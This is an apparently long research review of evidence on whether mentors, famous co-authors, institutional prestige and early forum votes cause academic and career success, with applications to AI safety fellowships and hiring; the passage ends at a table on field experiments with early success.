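About 75% of the mathematics papers listed their authors alphabetically, so the last name usually doesn't indicate who led the work. The low figure for mathematics therefore doesn't show that mathematicians manage without chaperones.

In Nature, the chance of moving up to last author was about 10% after one paper as a junior co-author and nearly 20% after four. In Physical Review D, a specialised physics journal, it was 25% regardless of how many junior papers a person had.

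The rise in Nature could mean that people learn to write for the journal, but someone with four Nature papers as a junior co-author has probably also worked in a strong laboratory, been in science longer, and impressed whoever kept putting them on projects. Sekara and colleagues acknowledge that good protégés tend to find good mentors and that their analysis doesn't account for this. They also had no data on rejected papers. If scientists without a chaperone rarely send their work to Nature, new last authors would be rare even if editors treated everyone alike. So their conclusion that junior scientists learn from senior colleagues how to publish in certain journals is plausible, but their data don't establish it.

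One result counts against the idea that chaperones mainly help people get past editors. If editors were harder on newcomers, the newcomers' papers they accepted should be unusually good. The team expected to find this, but in Nature, papers with new last authors received only about half as many citations in five years as papers with chaperoned or established ones. This isn't conclusive, because readers may also cite well-connected authors more, and an average is a poor guide to the borderline papers, where favouritism would matter most.

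### Early papers with top scientists

Li, Aste and colleagues (2019) asked in *Early coauthorship with top scientists predicts success in academic careers* whether even one paper with a top scientist makes a lasting difference. They defined top scientists as the most-cited 5% in their discipline in a given year. Their sample was 22,601 people in cell biology, chemistry, neuroscience and physics whose careers began between 1980 and 1998 and lasted at least 20 years. About 31% had published with a top scientist within three years of their first paper.

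The team then compared people with no more than ten citations in their first three years. They paired each junior researcher who had a top co-author with one who didn't, but who had similar numbers of papers and citations and similarly prestigious institutions.

| Field | Matched pairs | Average citations over 20 years, with an early top co-author | Without | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell biology | 468 | 362 | 282 | 28% |
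| Chemistry | 1,443 | 301 | 246 | 22% |
| Neuroscience | 1,602 | 383 | 326 | 18% |
| Physics | 1,362 | 394 | 288 | 37% |

Most of the lead came from later work. When the team left out papers from the first three years, the people with top co-authors were still 15% to 38% ahead. They were also 14% to 24% ahead in citations per paper, so they weren't just publishing more. Between their fourth and twentieth years, they worked with more top scientists than the people they were paired with, even without counting the ones they had started with.

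The relative gain from having a top co-author was largest for juniors outside the top 10% of their peers in institutional prestige, papers and citations. By year 20, 27.2% of those with a top co-author were top scientists themselves, compared with 15.7% of those without one. For juniors in the top 10% on all three, a top co-author made no difference. Li and colleagues conclude that less prestigious institutions have a lot of untapped talent, which better access to top scientists could bring out.

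Sorting on ability could also produce this pattern. A top scientist at a famous university works with many of the students who happen to be there. If the same scientist writes a paper with a student from an obscure university, somebody has probably noticed something special about that student. The co-authorship would then be stronger evidence of ability for the student from the obscure university, even if it helped neither student.

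The gap also looks smaller when the team controls for institutional prestige, early papers and early citations. In that regression, a top co-author raised the odds of being a top scientist in year 20 by 14% to 19%, depending on the field, which would lift a 20% chance to about 22% or 23%. This isn't directly comparable with the jump from 15.7% to 27.2%, because the regression covers everyone, including those for whom the co-author made no difference. Even so, much of the raw difference seems to reflect advantages that people already had.

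Other features of the study could make the benefit look too small. Everyone in it had stayed in science for 20 years. If an early top co-author helps weaker researchers stay, the survivors who had one will be less able on average than those who didn't, which is a form of collider bias. The matching also used citations from the same three years as the joint paper. Someone who earned five citations alongside a famous co-author may have been less promising than a match who earned five without one.

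Li and colleagues acknowledge that top scientists may attract the best students, but they think it more plausible that the collaboration itself helped, since the results were so systematic. That argument is weak, because top scientists can pick able juniors in all four fields.

Juniors outside the top 10% who had started with a top scientist also drew more citations on later papers written without any top co-authors, so their lead didn't depend entirely on having a famous name on each paper. Skill could explain this, but so could a reputation gained early.

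Krauss, Danús and Sales-Pardo (2023), in *Early-career factors largely determine the future impact of prominent researchers*, found that over 95% of the prominent researchers they studied had at least one of four early advantages, which included publishing with other prominent researchers. But they studied only people who had become prominent. Without knowing how many other scientists had the same advantages, we can't tell whether the advantages helped.

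### Why a co-author is not always a mentor

All these studies use author lists, which don't show who taught whom. *The Impact of Informal Mentorship in Academic Collaborations* (AlShebli et al., 2019) inferred mentorship from them, counting the senior scientist as a mentor whenever a junior and a senior scientist in the same discipline published together and both worked in the United States. This produced 2.5 million pairs of mentors and protégés. The team published a version in a journal in 2020 but soon retracted it, after critics objected that co-authorship doesn't measure mentoring.

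The measure could misidentify mentors. A junior scientist on a paper with twenty authors may never have spoken to the most senior one, while the postdoctoral researcher who supervised the work every day may count as too junior to be a mentor. One of the team's two measures of mentorship quality was how many citations a year the senior scientist had been getting before the first joint paper. This measures fame, so even a perfect study using it would measure the effect of having famous co-authors rather than the effect of good mentoring.

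The same caution applies to the chaperone effect and to early papers co-authored with top scientists. A study of doctoral advisers can avoid the problem by using records of who supervised whom.

### Advisers and their students

In *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010) used the Mathematics Genealogy Project, which records mathematicians' advisers and students, to count how many students each of 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960 trained. This is an unusual measure of success, but mathematicians who trained more students also published more and were more likely to belong to the US National Academy of Sciences.

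To work out how many students to expect, the team shuffled who had trained whom 1,000 times, keeping everyone's graduation date and number of students the same. When an adviser trained ten or more students over their career, the students who graduated in the first third of that career went on to train 29% more students of their own than expected, and those who graduated in the last third trained 31% fewer. Students of advisers who trained fewer than three went on to train 37% more than expected.

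Credit by association doesn't explain this well. A successful adviser is usually better known at the end of a career than at the start, so if the name mattered most, the late students should have done best. Malmgren and colleagues suggest that busy advisers may have given each student less time, or that ambitious students may have preferred advisers whose careers were still rising, but they can't tell these explanations apart. The finding is also weak evidence about recognition, because how many students people train depends partly on how many they want to train.

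The most ambitious study of advisers is Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, which covers 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They compared mentors who later won a scientific prize with mentors who never did, matched on eleven measures, such as citations, papers, number of students and university rank, up to the year of the prize. They looked only at students who had graduated before their mentor won. They reasoned that two mentors with similar records should attract equally good students, so any later difference between the students should come from a hidden skill that only one mentor had.

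The students of future prizewinners were 5.2 times as likely as the other students to win a prize and 4.4 times as likely to join the National Academy. With controls for factors such as the students' own citations, their odds were 2.1 times as high for a prize and 1.4 times as high for the academy. Both groups found first jobs at universities of similar rank. For about ten years the students of future prizewinners received fewer citations than the others, 28 a year against 37, and then they overtook them.

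Uzzi and his colleagues think the students had picked up tacit knowledge, such as how to choose a problem or present a result. The slow start makes it less likely that future prizewinners simply attracted students who already looked stronger. Roberta Sinatra, who worked on the chaperone study, told Chemistry World that its results were surprising "yet make total sense".

There are at least three other explanations, though. One is that students may have noticed differences between mentors that the matching didn't account for. *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis of mentor–mentee relationships* reports that most of the Nobel laureates Harriet Zuckerman interviewed had been selective in choosing their mentor, generally before either of them had won. If a few very able students recognised a future prizewinner, the students and the mentor would all have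 done well later without any teaching.

The student may also have helped the mentor win the prize. A professor with a brilliant student is more likely to share in a discovery that wins a prize ten years later. Ma and colleagues left joint papers out of the students' citation counts, but that doesn't rule out the student's contribution to the prize.

The mentor's fame may also have helped students once it arrived. Prizes and academy memberships often come late in a career, when the mentor may already be famous and able to put the student's name forward. In the same regressions, having a mentor in the National Academy roughly doubled a student's odds of joining it, but raised the odds of winning a prize by only about half. Academy members elect new members, so introductions by mentors would produce this pattern, although good scientists may also just train good scientists.

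In the regressions, students also did better if they worked on different topics from their mentor and wrote a small share of their papers with them. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that intellectual independence helps. But someone with a long, productive career will end up with a small share of papers from their student days anyway, so the small share is probably partly a result of success.

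### The dismissals in Nazi Germany

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law that removed Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most university professors. Within two years German universities had lost 18.3% of their mathematics professors, among them Richard Courant and John von Neumann. Some departments lost nobody, while Göttingen lost more than half of its mathematicians. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) used these uneven losses to study what happened to doctoral students.

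The dismissals make it possible to separate the effect of good professors from that of good students. Normally the best students go to the best departments, so their later success is weak evidence about the teaching. The dismissals caused the quality of some departments to collapse for reasons unconnected to their students' talent, and most of the vacant posts stayed empty for years. Most of the dismissed professors emigrated at once, which made it very hard for them to keep supervising. Waldinger had records of everyone who took a mathematics doctorate at a German university between 1923 and 1938, and followed their careers into the 1980s.

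He measured a department's quality by its professors' average citations. A fall of one standard deviation (a typical difference between departments) made a student 13 percentage points less likely to publish their dissertation in a top journal and 10 points less likely to ever become a full professor. It also reduced their lifetime citations by 6.3; the average student had about 11.

This is the best evidence in this area that senior people affect junior careers, and the effects are large. The estimates would be too high if other things got worse in the same departments at the same time, such as the treatment of Jewish students. They also measure the effect of the whole department, not the individual adviser. However, Times Higher Education reports that careers suffered most among students whose own supervisor had been highly cited, which suggests that the individual adviser mattered too.

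The study can't separate the four kinds of help, because a student whose adviser fled lost all of them at once. The effect on dissertations probably reflects skill and topics more than introductions, since a dissertation depends directly on supervision.

Waldinger's companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, found that the same dismissals did not affect the output of the remaining professors, at least not through the quality of their department. Their output did depend strongly on the quality of their co-authors, wherever those co-authors worked. He argues that the local department matters more to young researchers because they don't yet have a professional network outside it. If so, the same senior person can be far more valuable to a newcomer than to someone who already has other contacts.

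### When a star scientist dies

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied what scientists lose when an eminent collaborator dies. They identified 112 leading American life scientists who had died suddenly while still active in research, at an average age of 57, and excluded 136 others whose colleagues could have seen the death coming. Each star had an average of 47 co-authors on medical school faculties, whom the researchers compared with similar scientists whose star collaborators had not died.

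After the death, the co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. That is one or two fewer papers for someone who would otherwise have published 20. Close and recent collaborators lost slightly more than others, but the difference could be due to chance. So ongoing projects losing a key member does not fully explain the decline.

The team then tested whether the co-authors had lost ideas or access. If access mattered most, the losses should have been worse when the star was well connected to NIH funding or at the centre of a large network of collaborators. They were no worse in either case, and former trainees did not lose more than other co-authors. But co-authors lost more if they worked on topics close to the star's, or if the star was more highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the stars had been an irreplaceable source of ideas.

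This is good evidence that eminent collaborators contribute something real to research, at least for established scientists. Someone who works on the same topic may also lose an ally who argued for its importance. That would be a loss of access, though the result for NIH connections makes this less likely.

The study is less informative about people at the start of a career. All the co-authors held faculty posts, so any introductions that helped them get a first job came before the star's death. The death also took away only what the star would have given later. Co-authors kept the skills they had learned and the famous name on their old papers, so the study leaves out most of the benefit of both. Losing 5% to 8% of one's papers is also a much smaller setback than the German students had, but the two studies measure such different things that the comparison is only suggestive.

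### How this compares with an AI safety fellowship

AI safety mentors and fellows often publish together, so a fellow may leave with a paper that carries a well-known senior name. Such a paper is closest to the early papers that Li and colleagues studied, because even a single short collaboration counted there, whereas the German students and the students of future prizewinners had spent years with their advisers.

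At an hour a week, a MATS fellow gets about 12 hours with a mentor over twelve weeks, while a doctoral student would get around 200 with an adviser over four years. Even with an extension, a fellowship probably leaves less time to teach tacit skills than a doctorate does, especially if the mentor works remotely. Uzzi told Kellogg Insight that people pass on this kind of knowledge best face to face. A mentor needs much less time to suggest a topic, add their name to a paper or make an introduction.

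Introductions may also matter more in AI safety than in academic science, because a fellow from another field may know only their mentor at the organisations they hope to join. In Waldinger's terms, such a fellow is a young researcher without a network.

A short fellowship could still teach people a lot if they bring skills from elsewhere. *Exploring the identity development of the budding neuroscientist at postgraduate level* describes a 2018 study of nearly 19,000 researchers, which found that postdoctoral mentors contributed more to trainees' success than graduate advisers did. Trainees benefited mainly from combining what their two mentors knew, when the mentors' expertise differed slightly. A physicist who spends three months with an interpretability researcher (someone who studies how AI models work internally) might benefit in the same way.

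Selection is at least as strong a concern here as in the academic studies, because mentors who interview and test applicants learn things about them that a matched comparison would miss.

The application system offers a better comparison. Applicants can apply to many streams, so some must narrowly miss a place with a famous mentor and end up with a lesser-known one in the same cohort. They get the same stipend, housing and programme name as those who narrowly got in, and differ mainly in who mentored them. If the fellows with famous mentors did better only while their mentor was a co-author, or mostly found jobs at the mentor's own organisation, that would suggest their advantage came from credit or introductions. If reviewers who couldn't see any names also rated their independent work more highly, the mentors had probably taught them something.

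## Institutional pedigree in hiring

A junior researcher's CV shows where they trained as well as whom they worked with. Universities hire most of their professors from a small number of prestigious universities, where professors also publish more. Those universities may select more able people or make people more productive. The evidence is mostly descriptive, but it includes two matched comparisons of what happens after people change institutions. All of it comes from academic science, and nobody seems to have published comparable data on AI safety.

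### How to rank universities by their hires

In a faculty hiring network, each university is a point, and each professor is an arrow from the university that trained them to the one that employs them. The idea is that when a university hires someone, it is also judging the place that trained them.

Suppose four universities employ 20 professors, all of whom trained at one of the four.

| Trained at | Hired by A | Hired by B | Hired by C | Hired by D |
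|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The prestige ranking is the order of universities in which the fewest professors work at a higher-ranked university than the one that trained them. If the order is A, B, C, D, there are three such hires, or 15%: the B graduate at A, the C graduate at B and the D graduate at C. The other 17 professors moved down or stayed where they were. Swapping C and D raises the total to four, because the D graduate at C no longer counts as moving up but the two C graduates at D do. Every other order also gives more than three, so A, B, C, D is the prestige ranking.

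*Systematic inequality and hierarchy in faculty hiring networks* (Clauset, Arbesman and Larremore, 2015) applied this method to real universities. Hundreds of universities can be ordered in far too many ways to try them all, and many orders tie for the fewest upward hires. According to the extracts in the blog post *hierarchies in faculty hiring networks* (2015), the team repeatedly swapped two universities at random and kept the swap unless it increased the number of upward hires. They then averaged each university's position over many of the best rankings. A university's rank is uncertain if its position varies a lot between equally good rankings.

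A low share of upward hires doesn't prove that employers care about prestige. In the example, A trained half of the professors but hired only two, so most of its graduates had to take jobs at lower-ranked universities. If the 20 graduates had been assigned to the 20 jobs at random, about 2.4 of them on average would have moved up, fewer than the actual three. The example therefore contains no sign that employers prefer A's graduates. To detect a preference, researchers have to shuffle the real hires randomly, keeping the number of people each university trains and hires fixed, and check whether the real hierarchy is steeper than the shuffled ones.

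### How few universities train most professors

Clauset and colleagues studied nearly 19,000 professors in business, computer science and history in the United States and Canada. A quarter of the universities had trained 71% to 86% of the professors, depending on the discipline. Only 9% to 14% of professors worked somewhere more prestigious than the university that had trained them. In a Slate article, Clauset and a co-author (2015) reported that half of all professors came from 18 universities in computer science, 16 in business and 8 in history.

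*Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention* (Wapman, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a much larger study by some of the same researchers, found the same pattern almost everywhere. It covered 295,089 professors in 107 fields at 368 American universities between 2011 and 2020. Among those with American doctorates, 80% had trained at 20.4% of the universities, and five universities (Berkeley, Harvard, Michigan, Wisconsin–Madison and Stanford) had trained more than one in eight.

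They ranked universities with a different algorithm, SpringRank, which treats a department as prestigious if other prestigious departments hire its graduates. It looks for an order close to a perfect hierarchy but doesn't strictly minimise upward hires, so small differences from the 2015 figures may not mean much.

| Field or group of fields | Professors working somewhere more prestigious than where they trained |
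|---|---|
| Economics | 6% |
| Physics | 10% |
| Computer science | 12% |
| All humanities | 12% |
| All mathematics and computing | 13% |
| All medicine and health | 21% |

The economics and computer science figures come from the university's own account, CU Boulder (2022), and the physics figure comes from Physics Magazine. Across all the fields, the share ranged from 5% to 23%.

Both studies found that the hierarchies were steeper than shuffling would produce. In the 2015 study they were 19% to 33% stronger than the unequal numbers of graduates alone would explain. Wapman and colleagues found a significantly steeper hierarchy in 94 of the 107 fields. In a few, including pharmacy, immunology and pathology, hiring looked much as it would if employers ignored rank. In the other fields, employers seem to prefer graduates of high-ranked universities, or some quality that is more common among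 them.

A university's rank in one field tends to be close to its rank in others. For nearly half of the pairs of fields, the correlation between the two rankings was above 0.7. Perhaps a famous university's name helps its graduates even in departments that aren't especially good, or rich universities can afford good departments in many fields.

The differences continue after hiring. Professors who trained at universities that produce few professors were nearly twice as likely to leave the profession in any given year. They may have had less support or been weaker, and the data can't separate the two explanations. Wapman and colleagues stress that individual careers vary a great deal and that pedigree doesn't determine them.

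*The Dynamics of Faculty Hiring Networks* (2021) used simulations to investigate what could sustain such a hierarchy. The simulations best reproduced the inequality in real networks when the probability of hiring from a university was proportional to the number of its graduates already hired anywhere. This is the Pólya urn again, with universities in place of colours. Simulated universities rarely changed rank because the competition so strongly favoured those at the top. But as with individual careers, a good fit doesn't show that past hires cause later ones.

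### Where people trained and where they work

*Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment* (Way, Morgan and colleagues, 2019) uses matched comparisons of computer science professors to separate the effect of training from that of the workplace. It compares people with doctorates from similar universities who took jobs at very different ones, and people from very different universities who took similar jobs, also matching them on characteristics such as gender, subfield and whether they had done postdoctoral research. The study covers 2,453 professors at all 205 departments in the United States and Canada that grant computer science doctorates.

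| What the pair had in common | What differed | Papers in the first five years of the job | New citations in those years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally prestigious workplace | One had trained somewhere more prestigious | No significant difference | 301 more for the one with prestigious training |
| Equally prestigious training and similar earlier record | One worked somewhere more prestigious | 5.1 more for the one with the prestigious job | 344 more for the one with the prestigious job |

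Workplace predicted how much people published, while both workplace and training predicted how often others cited them. The average gaps are larger than the gap in a typical pair. The person with the more prestigious job published more in only 57% of pairs, and the median lead in citations was 112, compared with an average of 344.

Way and colleagues concluded that prestigious universities make their professors more productive, rather than simply hiring people who already published more. Professors hired ten places higher in the ranking had published, on average, only 0.28 more papers in the five years before they were hired. Prestigious departments also did not seem to be weeding out their less productive members, since about 72% of early-career professors were still in their first post several years later, whatever the department's prestige.

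These checks don't rule out sorting on ability as firmly as the paper suggests. The middle of the top fifth of departments is about 164 places above the middle of the bottom fifth. At 0.28 papers per ten places, professors in the top fifth would have published about 4.6 more papers before they were hired than those in the bottom fifth. That rough estimate is about a quarter of the 17-paper gap after hiring. The gap before hiring might be larger in proportional terms, because people usually publish less as students than as professors. Way and colleagues acknowledge that hiring committees may also notice things their matching missed, such as strong letters of recommendation or better prospects for funding.

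### What prestigious universities provide

Prestigious universities clearly provide more people to do the research. *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities* (Zhang, Wapman and colleagues, 2022) studied 78,802 professors in 25 disciplines and found that those at the most prestigious universities published about twice as much as those at the least prestigious. It separated the papers each professor wrote with students, postdocs and other junior members of their research group from the professor's other papers.

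In 12 of the disciplines, professors normally lead a group and publish with its members. Professors in these disciplines averaged 1.92 papers a year, compared with 1.05 in the others. Without the papers they wrote with group members, the averages were almost the same, at 0.74 and 0.78. In the disciplines with research groups, the most prestigious tenth of universities had on average 4.2 times as many funded students and postdocs per professor as the least prestigious tenth. But group members were hardly more productive at prestigious universities than elsewhere, so groups at prestigious universities published more mainly because they were bigger.

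The team then looked at 778 professors who had changed universities, and compared those who moved to universities with more funded junior researchers per professor to similar people who moved to ones with fewer. Three to four years after the move, those who had gone to the better-staffed universities had about 0.9 more people in their groups. This is the closest the study gets to a causal test, but it measures group size rather than the number of papers. Professors also choose when and where to move, and someone about to expand their group has a good reason to pick a university with plenty of students.

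Group size probably doesn't explain the whole productivity advantage at prestigious institutions. For each tenth higher in the prestige ranking, professors published 0.06 more papers a year with their group and 0.04 more without it. On those averages, papers with group members account for about three-fifths of the rise in output. The rest could come from the professors' ability, lighter teaching, better colleagues or something else. The abstract of *Untangling the network effects of productivity and prominence among scientists* (2022) reports that co-author networks can also explain a large proportion of the advantage.

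The number of junior researchers also depends on the professors. Professors often pay their assistants from grants they have won, so a department with many assistants may have many professors who are good at winning grants. This could be a compounding process, in which a grant pays for assistants who help produce papers, and the papers help win the next grant. It could also be sorting on ability, if more able professors win more grants.

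### The strongest case for sorting

None of this shows that hiring committees are wrong to prefer graduates of prestigious universities, who are probably stronger on average because their universities choose doctoral students from large pools of applicants. Miuccio, Liu and colleagues (2017) argue in *Six-fold over-representation of graduates from prestigious universities does not necessitate unmeritocratic selection* that a small average difference can produce a very large gap in hiring when there are few jobs.

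One study scored 1,871 psychology students by adding up the impact factors of the journals they had published in. (A journal's impact factor is roughly the average number of citations its recent papers get in a year.) Students at the top ten universities averaged 11.7 points, compared to 5.7 for students at lower-ranked ones. Most students in both groups had published nothing, so the groups overlapped heavily. If you picked one student from each group at random, the one from the top ten would be ahead only about 56% of the time, counting ties as half.

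About 5% of psychology graduates become professors. If committees ignored where people trained, they might hire everyone above a certain minimum score. Miuccio and colleagues assumed that scores follow an exponential curve, where many people score low and a few score very high. The share of a group that scores above the minimum is then e^(−minimum/average), and to hire 5% of all graduates the minimum has to be about 22.2 points. Graduates of the top ten universities score 11.7 on average, so about 15% of them would be hired. Other graduates score 5.7 on average, so about 2% of them would be hired. Graduates of the top ten would be almost eight times as likely to get a job, even though committees ignored where they trained. If the minimum were only 5 points, the shares would be about 65% and 41%, and the ratio would be 1.6.

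The argument is correct, so a large gap in hiring doesn't by itself show bias. However, the size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed curve. When the team left out students with no publications, the ratio fell from almost eight to about four. When they also stopped assuming a particular curve, it fell to about 2.5. The averages also weren't that similar, since students at the top ten scored twice as high.

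Publication scores also reflect more than ability. A student in a well-funded department may publish more because of the same advantages that professors there have, or because a well-known adviser's name is on the paper. A committee that hires on publications would then reward early access to these advantages, even if no one on it was impressed by a famous university. It would still be choosing well if that access had made the student a better researcher.

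The results of Way and colleagues arguably support sorting too. If committees had overrated prestigious training, people with less prestigious doctorates would have needed to be better to get the same job, and they should have outperformed their colleagues afterwards. Instead, they published about the same number of papers and got fewer citations. This is consistent with committees giving pedigree about the right weight, although readers may cite people from prestigious universities partly because of the name. The results are also averages over everyone hired, and favouritism would show up mostly among those who only just got the job.

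Salaries and later job moves provide more evidence for sorting. Garro-Marín, Kahn and Lang (2026) conclude in the abstract of *Do Elite Universities Overpay Their Faculty?* that elite universities pay more because they hire the most valued professors, not because they overpay. Professors who change jobs are as likely to move down the prestige ladder as up, and their salaries rise either way. So the steep hierarchy in hiring from doctorate to professorship doesn't seem to carry over to later moves. Once professors have a public research record, other universities may rely on it more than on pedigree. But a professor's market value also reflects what their current university has helped them do.

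Hiring committees probably consider both a candidate's institution and their publications, even for a first job. The abstract of *Gender, Productivity, and Prestige in Computer Science Faculty Hiring Networks* (Way, Larremore and Clauset, 2016) reports that hiring outcomes depended most directly on the candidate's publications and on the relative prestige of the hiring university and the candidate's own. It seems likely, then, that a good workplace raises output and that stronger people are more likely to get into one. Nobody has measured how much of the gap in first jobs comes from ability.

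### Educational and employer backgrounds in AI safety

No one appears to have published a hiring network for AI safety, which would link the place that trained each person to their employer. Programmes' counts of what their alumni do usually cover only the employer. It is hard to infer feeder patterns from an alumnus's current employer without also knowing their university and any earlier employers.

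The entry requirements and mentor lists that programmes published in 2026 make it plausible that certain courses lead to certain fellowships, and those fellowships to jobs with the mentors' employers. They don't show how many people take that route, or whether it was more common in 2026 than in 2025. There also seem to be no field-wide figures on where fellows and mentors studied or previously worked.

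Anyone who builds such a network will need to change the ranking method, because universities both train and hire professors, whereas a fellowship trains people and employs few of them. Suppose a fellowship sends ten people to two AI companies and hires nobody from either. If it ranks above both companies, none of those moves goes up, so the method would put the fellowship at the top, even though most of the fellows presumably saw the company job as a step up.

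One could instead rank employers by how researchers move between them. But a move from one AI company to another reflects what the researcher wants, including pay and the company's approach to safety, as well as whom the new employer values. Data on which job people took when they had two offers would be more informative, but employers rarely publish it.

Small samples would be a problem for any of these methods. In the four-university example, the order of C and D depends on three hires. If D had hired one fewer of C's graduates, the two would have tied. Suppose each move between two AI safety organisations has a 60% chance of being from the first to the second. With five recorded moves, there is about a 32% chance that most go from the second to the first, compared with about 7% for 51 moves. A single year of hiring at a few small organisations could therefore produce a ranking that is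 mostly noise.

One remedy is to rank groups of institutions instead of individual ones. *An analysis of doctoral prestige and faculty composition* grouped universities into tiers to study Canadian mechanical engineering, where 22% of institutions had trained 78% of the professors. For AI safety, the groups might be AI companies, nonprofit research groups, government bodies and universities. Combining several years of hires would also help, though the field changes so quickly that older hires may reflect a different job market.

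To study the effect of the workplace without ranking anyone, researchers could take two fellows from the same cohort who had done similar work but joined different kinds of employer, and compare what they did next. They could also compare colleagues at the same organisation who had trained in different places. Papers would be an awkward measure of output because companies keep some of their research private, so reviewers might need to judge a sample of each person's work.

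In AI safety, the equivalent of a large research group is probably computing power, colleagues, and access to models that the public can't use. A researcher at a large AI company may produce more than an equally able person working alone on a small grant. Way and colleagues warn against directly comparing the productivity of professors at different universities, because their environments differ so much. A funder choosing between a company researcher and an independent one has the same problem, and would learn more by asking what each did with the resources they had.

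## Early votes and reputation on online forums

Much of the public discussion of AI safety takes place on three websites that run on largely the same software. LessWrong is a forum about reasoning and AI, the Alignment Forum is for technical work on making AI systems do what people intend, and the EA Forum is for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. People can publish on LessWrong or the EA Forum without a degree or a job in the field, so a popular post can be someone's first success. Readers vote on posts, and their votes affect which posts other people see.

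In experiments on other websites, adding one early vote at random changed the average final score of a post or comment by anywhere from zero to more than a third. This evidence is causal, but it comes from studies of songs, news sites, crowdfunding and petitions. The evidence about the three forums is descriptive and comes mostly from their published rules.

### How early votes could compound

Early votes raise a post's place on the page, so more people see it and some of them vote for it too. Readers also usually see a post's score before they vote, and a high score may lead them to think better of the post. Either effect could occur without the other.

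Early votes are rarely random. According to *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016), strangers on the news site Digg would see a post only after a burst of votes from the poster's friends, so only users with many friends could hope to reach the front page. The paper also mentions a survey in which Reddit users said that other people's votes had little effect on their own.

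### Parallel music markets

MusicLab, the online experiment with song downloads, also shows how much popularity can vary by luck. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, recruited 14,341 participants, mostly from a website for teenagers, and ran the experiment twice. The eight groups that could see download counts were separate "worlds", each with its own counts. The researchers measured a song's quality by the choices of the group that saw no counts.

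In the first experiment, each participant saw the songs in a random order, so the download counts could only affect people's opinions. In the second, the most downloaded songs were at the top of a single list, as on a forum. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group without counts, and the ranked list made them more unequal still.

The ranked list also made success harder to predict. Salganik and colleagues measured this by how much a song's share of downloads varied between worlds. The worlds had the same songs and the same kind of participants, so knowing more about either would not have removed this unpredictability. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

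In a later experiment, Salganik and Watts showed people a false ranking of songs that reversed their true popularity. According to Glenski and Weninger, some of the false popularity became real over time.

Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets than in their experiment, because their participants chose among only 48 songs, took part once and could not discuss the songs. But teenagers choosing a free song have little reason to think hard about it. Someone judging an argument about AI may rely less on other people's opinions, or may rely on them more if the argument is hard to follow.

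### Random votes on comments and posts

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor ran the best-known experiment with random votes, on an unnamed news site. Over five months, they gave 101,281 new comments an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote. MIT News reports that the first person to see a comment they had up-voted was 32% more likely to up-vote it than the first person to see an untouched one. If 5% of first viewers would normally have up-voted a comment, about 6.6% now did. The up-voted comments ended with average scores 25% higher.

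The down-votes had no lasting effect. According to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, comments that started with a down-vote got more down-votes from later readers, but also enough extra up-votes to cancel them out. Duncan Watts, one of the MusicLab researchers, wondered whether this happened because the site's users were generally positive.

The extra up-votes in the experiment could have worked by attracting people who were inclined to be generous or by changing people's opinions. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, says the team found little sign of the first. But the proportion of up-votes rose within the same groups of users, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

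*Meta*, a LessWrong post, points out that the news site didn't sort its comments by popularity, so the gain can't have come from a better place on the page. The post infers that the bias would be worse on a forum that does, such as LessWrong.

Glenski and Weninger ran an experiment on Reddit between September 2013 and January 2014. Every two minutes, a program picked a new post and gave it an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote. A second program did the same with comments on posts that were rising in popularity. The programs voted zero to sixty minutes after picking a post or comment, and the researchers recorded its score after four days, leaving out their own vote.

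| What received the vote | Sorted by votes? | Effect of one up-vote on the average final score | Effect of one down-vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101,281 comments on the unnamed news site | No | +25% | No significant change |
| 93,019 posts on Reddit | Yes | +11% | −5% |
| 96,486 comments on Reddit | Yes | No significant gain | −37% |

So sorting by votes does not seem to make every early vote matter more. Glenski and Weninger think the posts gained mainly because an up-vote made them more visible. Reddit shows only the top 200 comments under a post by default, so in a long discussion a single down-vote may have been enough to hide a comment. An up-vote could do less for comments that were already easy to see.

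The result for comments is also less reliable than the result for posts. The program was supposed to choose each treatment equally often, which would have put about 32,000 comments in each group, but 35,704 got an up-vote, 31,830 got a down-vote and 28,952 got neither. Chance would almost never produce groups that uneven. If some comments dropped out of the data for reasons connected with the votes, the groups may not have been comparable.

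Most Reddit posts ended with a score of two or less regardless of how the researchers voted. The extra up-vote mattered mainly for the posts that did well. It made a post about 25% more likely to reach a score of 2,000, though the estimate must be imprecise because so few posts get that far. Delaying the vote by up to an hour made little difference for posts, perhaps because it was still among the first votes that most posts received.

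The effects also varied by topic and community. On the news site, up-votes had a lasting effect on comments about politics, culture and business, but no detectable effect on comments about economics or IT. On Reddit, an up-vote had a significant effect in only 22% of the 500 communities the researchers looked at most closely. A null result for one topic or community may only mean that it had too few posts to detect an effect.

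### What a bigger head start adds

In *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics*, Arnout van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues (2014) tested whether random early success helps on four quite different websites by giving it to some people or projects and withholding it from others. Van de Rijt later worked on the study of Dutch grants. *Success really does breed success* (2014), a summary from University College London, gives the results for all four sites.

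| Website | What the researchers gave | Later success | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter (crowdfunding) | A donation | At least one more donation | 39% | 70% |
| Epinions (product reviews) | A "very helpful" rating | Rated "very helpful" two weeks later | 77% | 90% |
| Wikipedia | An award for editors | At least one more award in five months | 31% | 40% |
| Change.org (petitions) | Twelve signatures | At least one more signature | 52% | 66% |

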